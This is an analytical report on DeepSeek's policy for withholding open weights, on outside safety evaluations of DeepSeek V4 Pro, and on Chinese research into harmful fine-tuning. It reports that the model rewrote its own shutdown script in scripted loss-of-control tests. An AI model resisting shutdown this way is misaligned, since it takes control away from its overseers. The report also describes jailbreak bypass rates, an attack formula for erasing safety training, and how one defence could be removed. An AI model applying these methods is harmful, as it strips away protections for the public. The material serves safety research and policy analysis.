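On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, which for the first time set out when it would withhold a model's weights. Few Chinese developers had published anything comparable. METR's undated review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none from mainland China.

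观察者网, a Chinese news site, found on December 4 that the policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and based its account on copies that users had saved. The site gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may be revising it.

DeepSeek says in the document that it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. It argues that published weights speed up research, let outsiders check a model's behaviour, and let users keep their data on their own machines. But it acknowledges that a developer loses much of its control after publication, so it assesses open-weight release separately from access through its website and API. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for the hosted service doesn't automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights.

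The policy covers four risk areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether the model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuasion or deception that affects large populations or influential decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** situations in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

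In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that overall rankings don't count, so a model with average general ability can still reach the top tier in cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
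|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin; approval from the ethics committee |

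A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the analysis estimates how close a model comes to it. DeepSeek based its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. The framework defines a risk by where people deploy the model, who might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would help them.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also took part in three of the four attack papers with a confirmed Chinese institution. This is the clearest link between Chinese research on harmful fine-tuning and a major developer's release policy, but it doesn't show that the papers influenced the red lines, because a large laboratory can have separate teams for the two subjects.

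For each harm, DeepSeek's evaluators record the severity, the likelihood, and the uncertainty and its sources. They also record how much risk the model adds on its own and how much it adds to a growing total, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing the ability may be hard, since fine-tuning often restores what a developer has trained a model to forget.

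The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, law and product development. It can invite outside experts, but the decision stays inside the company. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them. It also reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell how large a released L3 model's safety margin was.

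### How the tiers would work in practice

The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, because it would add little to what attackers can already download. But if every developer reasoned this way, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The requirement to record a model's contribution to the total risk could prevent this, depending on how much weight the committee gives it.

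The middle tier may also be narrow. By Raschka's measure of general ability, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about three months in early December. If the gap in a risk area is similar, about three months of progress separates a model that just reaches L2 from one that reaches L3.

The gap can disappear in a particular skill. GLM-5.3, for example, rivals leading closed models at finding software vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's system, a model like this could count as L3 if tested on finding vulnerabilities but not if tested on exploiting them. The choice of test could therefore determine whether DeepSeek publishes the weights.

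### Which safeguards remain after release

At L2, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is close to a requirement for tamper resistance, but most of the measures 程 lists would do little against someone who fine-tunes the model.

| Measure in the policy | Effect after someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remains; an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge |
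| Safety training | Remains at first; a short period of harmful fine-tuning can remove it |
| Service-level safeguards | Absent |
| Licence and acceptable-use terms | May deter companies; put no technical obstacle in an attacker's way |
| Model card and technical report | Help honest users deploy the model safely |
| Monitoring public reports and research | Can improve the next model; cannot change copies people already have |

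According to 程, DeepSeek's licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms named in the policy. But DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in October under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use a model. To prohibit people who run the model themselves from causing these harms, the company would need a different licence or separate terms.

None of the measures reported for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is a training defence such as Booster, TAR, CTRAP or SDD. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material is the closest to an academic proposal, since it resembles the filtering in Deep Ignorance. A company could be using another defence without disclosing it, although the independent tests give developers little reason to use one.

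### Testing without filters and testing after fine-tuning

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four risk areas without service-level safeguards, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes this as testing the model in the form downstream users could run.

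But downstream users can also retrain the model. A test without filters leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has its safety training and may refuse many requests. Malicious fine-tuning removes the refusals, so a test run afterward measures what the model can do without them. In an invented example, a model helps with 2% of dangerous requests on the company's website, 10% without the filters, and 95% after an hour of harmful fine-tuning. The test DeepSeek describes would find the 10% rate, but an attacker with the weights could reach 95%.

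None of the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions a test after malicious fine-tuning. Whether the full internal policy requires one is unclear.

The omission would matter because DeepSeek assesses risk by asking what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but isn't inclined to from one that can and is inclined to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model, but when the weights are published, the lack of a harmful inclination is poor protection because inclinations are what fine-tuning changes most easily. Refusals can also make a dangerous model look incapable if evaluators don't remove them before measuring its abilities.

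OpenAI ran the stricter test on its own open-weight model before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's training system, which is better than most attackers could build. The tampered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not a substantial advance on them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

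Like DeepSeek's tiers, the study is limited because part of its reassurance came from a comparison with open-weight models that were already public, including Chinese ones. It also measured what fine-tuning could achieve in 2025, and later attackers may have better data and methods. Even so, it tested the situation that publishing weights creates. DeepSeek trains models of this kind, so it has the skills and equipment to run a similar test.

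### Outside evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Two organisations tested successive versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. In May, FAR AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that it had bypassed the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. One bypass was already public and worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had apparently not trained the model to withstand it.

DeepSeek then commissioned an outside evaluation of the version it had released on August 13. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms protect the evaluation's independence, although Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek took its red lines from.

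Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the August version was safer than its predecessor but its protections were still fragile, which it describes as a concern for companies that run the model on their own servers. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) also reports improvements, but says people can bypass the safeguards.

In the best-known result, which concerned loss of control, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases when tested without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that these were scripted tests, not incidents in ordinary use. The difference still shows how much a hosted model's safety can depend on protections that people who download the weights don't receive.

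Neither result measures tamper resistance. Faisal describes Concordia AI's testing as black-box, meaning the evaluators gave the model inputs and examined its outputs without changing the weights. FAR AI's result also concerns bypasses, which leave the model's safety training in place. If safeguards fail this often without retraining, an attacker may have little need for fine-tuning. But a future version that withstands every bypass could still lose its refusals after brief harmful training.

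In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the leading models' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold. Risk can rise even as refusals improve, because a model's capabilities can grow faster than its safeguards. For open-weight models, the growth in capabilities matters more, since an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the capabilities.

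### What Chinese rules cover

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to organisations that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers are responsible for the content and must use lawful training data. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

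The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They don't mention publishing weights. On a plain reading, DeepSeek's chatbot falls under the rules, but uploading weights to Hugging Face does not by itself amount to offering a service. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model would have its own duties under the measures, while someone who fine-tunes the model for private use would not. Other laws would still apply to any crime committed with it.

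These rules give developers a strong reason to control what their models say to the Chinese public, but a weaker one to make safeguards survive retraining. DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei and Zhejiang University presented in September 2025, is an example of the safety work that results. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that its developers adapted DeepSeek's open-weight model so that it would not produce toxic speech, politically sensitive content or incitement to illegal behaviour. Huawei could add these restrictions because the weights were public, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can likewise try to remove its restrictions by retraining it.

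Voluntary guidance covers more of the problem. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024, the second a year later and the third in September 2026. (This is not the risk management framework that DeepSeek used.) The first edition warned that a security flaw in a foundation model can pass to models fine-tuned from it. In harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, the original model may be reasonably safe, and the person who adapts it introduces the danger.

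Chinese rules are not unusual in leaving this gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulation in several parts of the world, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that developers cannot recall and whose safeguards people can bypass through fine-tuning.

Foreign law may have influenced DeepSeek more directly. The four risk areas in its policy closely match the four systemic risks that developers assess under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek offers its models in Europe, so it has a reason to use the same categories. The similarity could also reflect an international consensus about which risks matter most.

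### Tiered governance

Chinese developers were still releasing open-weight models in August 2026, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Observers had predicted since R1's release in January 2025 that the Chinese government would eventually force developers to close their models. Government support has contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that this support was not guaranteed to last.

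Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on July 17, 2026. The Strategist suggested that his speech prompted Alibaba's promise to open Qwen-3.8. If so, at least one major company took the speech as encouragement to release more rather than as a warning about tampering.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that the Chinese government is converging on a three-tier system. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. This argument rests on their interpretation of official signals rather than on a law already in force. New Chinese controls on AI exports followed in October, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

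Like the system that Cheung and Wang describe, DeepSeek's tiers leave weaker models unrestricted and subject stronger ones to closer review. But DeepSeek would keep the weights of an unacceptably risky model private, whereas the government might allow the most sensitive models to circulate within China. Restricting models to China would reduce foreign access, but it would not stop users there from fine-tuning them, and a single leaked copy would defeat the restriction.

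Either kind of review could help guard against tampering if the reviewers fine-tuned the model for harm before deciding whether to approve it. A review that examined only the original model's answers could approve a model that became dangerous after an hour of further training.

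## Did open release set the research agenda?

The claim that open release led Chinese groups to study harmful fine-tuning has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, the problem became urgent for researchers in China because of Chinese developers' own culture of open release. In the broad version, it became urgent because of downloadable models from anywhere, including Meta's Llama. Much of the evidence for the broad version only weakly supports the narrow one.

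### What the claim predicts

If Chinese releases drove the research, papers by Chinese groups should cite open release as a reason for the work, assume that the attacker has downloaded the weights, and test Chinese models. Such papers should also become more common after major Chinese releases.

Some of these predictions would provide stronger evidence than others. A stated motive is fairly direct evidence, although researchers can choose whichever reason makes an introduction persuasive. The attack setting is harder to choose just for persuasion, because it determines which attacks and defences make sense. The choice of models is weaker evidence, since researchers outside China also test Qwen. Growth counts as evidence only if it exceeds the general growth in research on the topic.

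The table below checks the first three predictions against 12 papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution. Earlier sections described ten of them. Of the other two, *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of removing safety training, and *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for released weights. The 12 papers are not a random sample, so the counts are only a rough guide.

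| Paper | Date | Reason for the work | Attack setting | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Shadow Alignment | October 2023 | Open release exposes models to misuse | Downloaded weights | Llama 2, Falcon, Vicuna, InternLM, Baichuan 2 |
| Yi and colleagues, open-access models | October 2023 | Open release lets attackers work in secret | Downloaded weights | Llama 2, Baichuan 2 |
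| Ji and colleagues, elasticity | June 2024 | To explain why safety training is fragile | None in particular | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Targeted Vaccine | October 2024 | The Vaccine defence needs too much memory | Hosted | Llama 2 |
| Gong and colleagues | February 2025 | Earlier studies used incompatible tests | Both | Llama 2, Mistral, Beaver |
| Yi and colleagues, CTRAP | May 2025 | Customers can abuse hosted fine-tuning | Hosted | Gemma 2, Llama 2, Qwen2 |
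| SDD | 2025 | Attackers can fine-tune open weights | Downloaded weights | — |
| Your Agent May Misevolve | September 2025 | Agents may become unsafe as they train themselves | No attacker | Qwen2.5, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 3.1 |
| HarmRLVR | October 2025 | Reinforcement learning might remove safety training | Downloaded weights | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation |
| Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning | 2026 | To explain why safety training wears off | None in particular | Gemma 2 |
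| When Safety Routing Breaks | 2026 | To find what remains after a model stops refusing | None in particular | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, Gradient Immunity | August 2026 | Most defences assume a host or cooperative users | Downloaded weights, with one part protected | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 |

### Motives

At least four of the 12 papers give open release as a reason for the work: Shadow Alignment, the study of open-access models, SDD and Gradient Immunity. The first two are the earliest. In Shadow Alignment, Yang and colleagues begin with the growing release of powerful models. They support open release and say they want to protect it from misuse. They recommend filtering harmful text out of training data, making safeguards harder to remove, and building models that destroy themselves when someone trains them for harm.

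Yi and colleagues argue that a company such as OpenAI can update its hosted model when it discovers a new jailbreak, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can manipulate it offline and in secret. This argument comes from the final version of their paper, published ten months after the first, so it may partly reflect what they learned in between.

Both papers name Llama 2 and Chinese models as examples of the trend. Chinese releases were therefore part of what concerned these researchers, but neither paper singles them out. This supports the claim that open release in general set the research agenda more than the narrower claim that Chinese releases did.

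None of the introductions discussed here explains how the researchers chose the problem. Researchers write introductions to argue that a finished paper matters, but they may have started the work for another reason, such as a supervisor's interests, a grant or code left over from an earlier project. Interviews or personal accounts would be better evidence, but the case for either version of the claim currently includes none from a Chinese researcher.

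### Settings and models

Five of the papers assume an attacker who has all or nearly all of the weights. Two concern hosted fine-tuning, one covers both settings, and four don't depend on either.

CTRAP is the hardest of these to explain as a response to Chinese releases. It appeared in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek-R1, when interest in Chinese open-weight models was high. Yet Yi and colleagues at Nankai University motivate their work by the commercial success of hosted fine-tuning. Their attacker is a customer who uploads harmful data to get a model that will write malicious code or fake news. CTRAP is applied before any customer trains the model, so the team could easily have presented it as protection for published weights.

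All 11 papers for which the table lists models tested at least one from Meta or Google, and at least eight also tested a Chinese model family. Beaver, in the study by Gong and colleagues, falls in between because Peking University trained it from a version of Llama. If domestic releases had been the main concern, some of these papers would probably have tested only Chinese models. Instead, they tested Qwen and Baichuan alongside Llama or Gemma, and studies from other countries also tested Qwen alongside those models.

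### What research on released weights looks like

Gong and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, show that people can tamper with a model in more ways when they have its weights than when they use a closed service. Someone with the weights can rewrite the system prompt, fine-tune the model by any method, or edit what it has learned. A customer of a closed service can only upload fine-tuning data and cannot choose the training algorithm.

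They also invented an attack that needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. It trains the model to process harmful requests internally as if they were harmless ones:

minimise D(harmful requests now, harmless requests originally) + λD(harmless requests now, harmless requests originally)

Here D is the average distance between the model's internal representations of two sets of requests. The first term moves the representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. The second keeps the representations of ordinary requests close to the original, and λ sets the balance. This attack requires access to the model's internal activations, which closed services don't give customers.

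The two settings also favoured different defences. Erasing harmful material before release made the original models less harmful but did not protect them from fine-tuning. On a closed service, the best defence was to repair the model after the customer had fine-tuned it, and this kept working through several rounds of attack and repair. A developer cannot repair models that others fine-tune from published weights.

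Huang and colleagues, led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, designed Gradient Immunity for open release. They argue that most existing defences suit hosted fine-tuning or rely on users to follow extra safety steps. Under their proposal, the developer would publish a model with mostly trainable weights but protect a small component after the last layer, which is meant to stop harmful examples from changing the model.

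Let h be the row of numbers that represents one token at that point. The first part of the component computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed matrix. The expression in brackets is a single number, so this step stretches h without changing its direction. The developer chooses W so that hW is close to zero for known harmful examples. The second part of the component reverses the stretch, so the model's answers stay the same. During fine-tuning, a rule discards the gradient from any example for which

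‖hW‖/‖h‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets before release.

Suppose h has only two numbers and W keeps only the second. A harmless example with h = (3, 4) gives hWhᵀ = 16, so the first part produces (48, 64) and the second part divides by 16 to recover (3, 4). The ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. A harmful example with h = (3, 0.1) has a ratio of about 0.03. With τ = 0.1, the model learns from the first example and ignores the second.

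In the experiments, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B from 1% to 74% on one set of harmful requests. With protection, the rate stayed at 1%, and it did not change in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. These results are less impressive because the developer had already used the attacker's examples to build the component or set the threshold, so the rule discarded every harmful gradient and the model learned nothing from the attack. On the BeaverTails data, the threshold also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen3 14B and 31% for Llama.

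The component is also vulnerable to removal. Its two parts together return h unchanged, so by the chain rule an ordinary gradient would also pass through them unchanged. The protection comes from the added rule that discards gradients. An attacker who could find and delete that rule could train the model normally, and deleting the whole component would not change the model's answers. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or bypass the component, and suggest merging it with neighbouring computations to make it harder to remove. The attacker they consider therefore has less control than someone with an ordinary open-weight model, even though the paper is about release.

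### Timing

The three founding attack papers appeared in early October 2023, too early for DeepSeek-R1 to have inspired them. Meta had released Llama 2 that July, but R1 did not appear until January 2025. By then, 12 of the 23 attacks and 31 of the 38 defences in the Georgia Tech survey by Huang and colleagues were public.

Baichuan, InternLM and Qwen models came out in the summer of 2023, so these earlier Chinese releases could have influenced the first papers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest link because it released InternLM and then co-wrote a paper describing an attack on it. But a shared expectation among Chinese developers that strong models should be open cannot have caused the first papers, because it formed later. Moonshot's founder still opposed releasing a leading model in 2024, and Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 models only in 2025.

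Hosted fine-tuning was spreading at the same time. Qi and colleagues, the American team behind one of the October 2023 papers, cite both Meta's release of Llama and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo as reasons more people were customising models. The effect of open weights therefore can't be separated from that of commercial fine-tuning on the evidence of that summer.

It is harder to establish whether Chinese groups wrote more on the subject after R1. Seven of the 12 papers in the table came out after its release, not counting the study by Gong and colleagues. That study appeared at a conference five weeks after the release, so the team had almost certainly finished most of the work beforehand. But the sample is too small and unsystematic to measure growth, and later papers were added to the survey selectively.

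Even a clear rise in Chinese papers after R1 would need to be compared with the trend elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose Chinese groups wrote 10 papers in the year before R1 and 20 in the year after, while groups elsewhere went from 30 to 60. Chinese output would have doubled, but its share would have stayed at 25%. R1 might have increased interest everywhere, or the topic might have grown for unrelated reasons. Neither would show that Chinese releases had a special effect on Chinese researchers.

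Policy discussion in China also came later than the first papers. In late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, warned that open-source communities make misuse easier. Its example was KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool shared on GitHub that took under five minutes to install. In *ChinAI #343*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, Ding cites another analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive.

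In the same period, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned more directly that fine-tuned models without safeguards could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Such warnings may encourage further research, but they came two years after Shadow Alignment.

### Other explanations

Researchers need downloadable weights even when they study hosted fine-tuning. The Georgia Tech survey defines the problem around companies that host models, but its own experiments use Llama 2 7B. Huang and colleagues started from the base version because they needed to do the safety training themselves and then measure how fine-tuning undid it, which a commercial service would not have allowed. The CTRAP team also used downloaded models to simulate a host.

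Most of this research, whatever its motive, therefore depends in practice on open release. The developer's nationality matters little, since a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta works as well as one from Alibaba. This fits the mix of models in the table better than the narrow version of the claim does. It also helps explain why CTRAP still used Llama 2 in 2025, since a familiar model makes a new defence easier to compare with older ones. But researchers everywhere can run these cheap experiments, so their availability can't explain an unusually strong Chinese interest, if there is one.

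After the first papers, researchers also worked on problems raised by earlier attacks and defences. The survey describes how companies responded to the early attacks by filtering customers' data, which led researchers to look for disguised examples and for harmless data that weakens safety. Early defences turned out to depend on the learning rate and other settings, so researchers developed more defences. Targeted Vaccine and CTRAP each respond to a weakness in earlier defences, and neither needed a new open-weight release to prompt it.

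Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* described Chinese research on robustness, meaning resilience to outside interference, as still strong in 2024. Researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI had used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had rewritten ordinary requests as computer code to test whether models' safety training still worked. A group with this experience could move to fine-tuning attacks and still be studying how an adversary makes a model misbehave.

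The researchers' backgrounds in security could explain why they recognised the problem and had the skills to study it. Most of the CTRAP team worked at Nankai's College of Cyber Science. Gong and colleagues presented their study at a network security conference, and one of them also belonged to a laboratory for cryptography and information security. Open release could still be the reason they considered the problem urgent.

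Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese safety papers had more than doubled by spring 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. If harmful fine-tuning had kept its share of that research, the number of papers on it would have grown just as fast. General growth could therefore plausibly explain much of any increase. Testing this would also require data on the total output of Chinese machine-learning research, because safety research may have grown with the wider field.

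BeaverTails, a Peking University dataset, made later experiments easier but does not explain the first ones, which used other data. It was already public when Shadow Alignment appeared, but that paper used questions written by GPT-4 and answers from an older OpenAI model. Yi and colleagues took their harmful answers from a 2023 competition on hidden behaviour in AI models. Targeted Vaccine, CTRAP and Gradient Immunity later used BeaverTails.

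BeaverTails and the later elasticity study came from one group, and Jiaming Ji led the work on both. The elasticity study used the BeaverTails dataset to examine why safety training fails to last. The problem statement in its introduction concerns the fragility of safety training in general and does not mention open release. The group's existing interest in safety training is enough to explain why it took up the topic.

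A company that hosts a model may be liable for the model's output. The Georgia Tech survey mentions that customers might exploit this to get a provider into legal trouble, and it cites SB 1047, a proposed California law. Gong and colleagues also mention legal liability as a reason for safety training, citing the European Union's AI Act.

Chinese law could create the same concern, since it makes providers responsible for the content their services generate. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that Chinese evaluations focus more than foreign ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Liability would lead researchers towards hosted fine-tuning, the setting of CTRAP and Targeted Vaccine. However, CTRAP's introduction emphasises misuse, not legal trouble, and Gong and colleagues' introduction cites European law without mentioning Chinese rules. Liability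 is a reasonable explanation for commercial interest in the problem, but there is little direct evidence that it motivated these researchers.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (preventing AI from causing harm) and security (protecting it from attack). Concordia AI translates the Chinese term for the field as "safety/security" when its meaning is ambiguous, and Ding does the same in the title of CAICT's report. Harmful fine-tuning is both a security and a safety problem, because it is an attack on the model that leads it to produce harmful answers. Researchers who think of safety and security as one field might be more likely to study it.

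This explanation is hard to test, and nothing in the papers shows that the word influenced anyone's choice of topic. English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but researchers who write in English also mix the two concepts. The Georgia Tech survey, for example, classifies itself under "security and privacy" but describes the problem as a failure of safety alignment.

### The same research in other countries

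Researchers outside China's open-release culture took up tamper resistance at about the same time. A group led from Dalhousie University in Canada published RepNoise in May 2024, and American researchers published TAR that August. American and British researchers followed with Deep Ignorance a year later. TAR and Deep Ignorance both aim to protect open-weight models, as their full titles state.

Open release is also a prominent motive elsewhere. The motivation section of *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* is headed "Meta's Ongoing Release of Open Models". Zloczower and colleagues, at universities in Israel and India, begin by observing that developers increasingly publish weights.

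This research therefore did not require a Chinese release culture. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether that culture helped, because the United States had its own major publisher of open weights. Canada, Israel and India are better comparisons, since none of them had a publisher on the scale of Meta or Alibaba. Researchers there still studied the problem, as might be expected when models published in one country are equally available to researchers in others.

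Georgia Tech's early defences assumed that a company hosts the model, and the Chinese teams that worked with Tiansheng Huang on Targeted Vaccine and CTRAP kept that assumption. In these two cases, collaboration with an American group predicts the choice of problem better than Chinese companies' release policies do.
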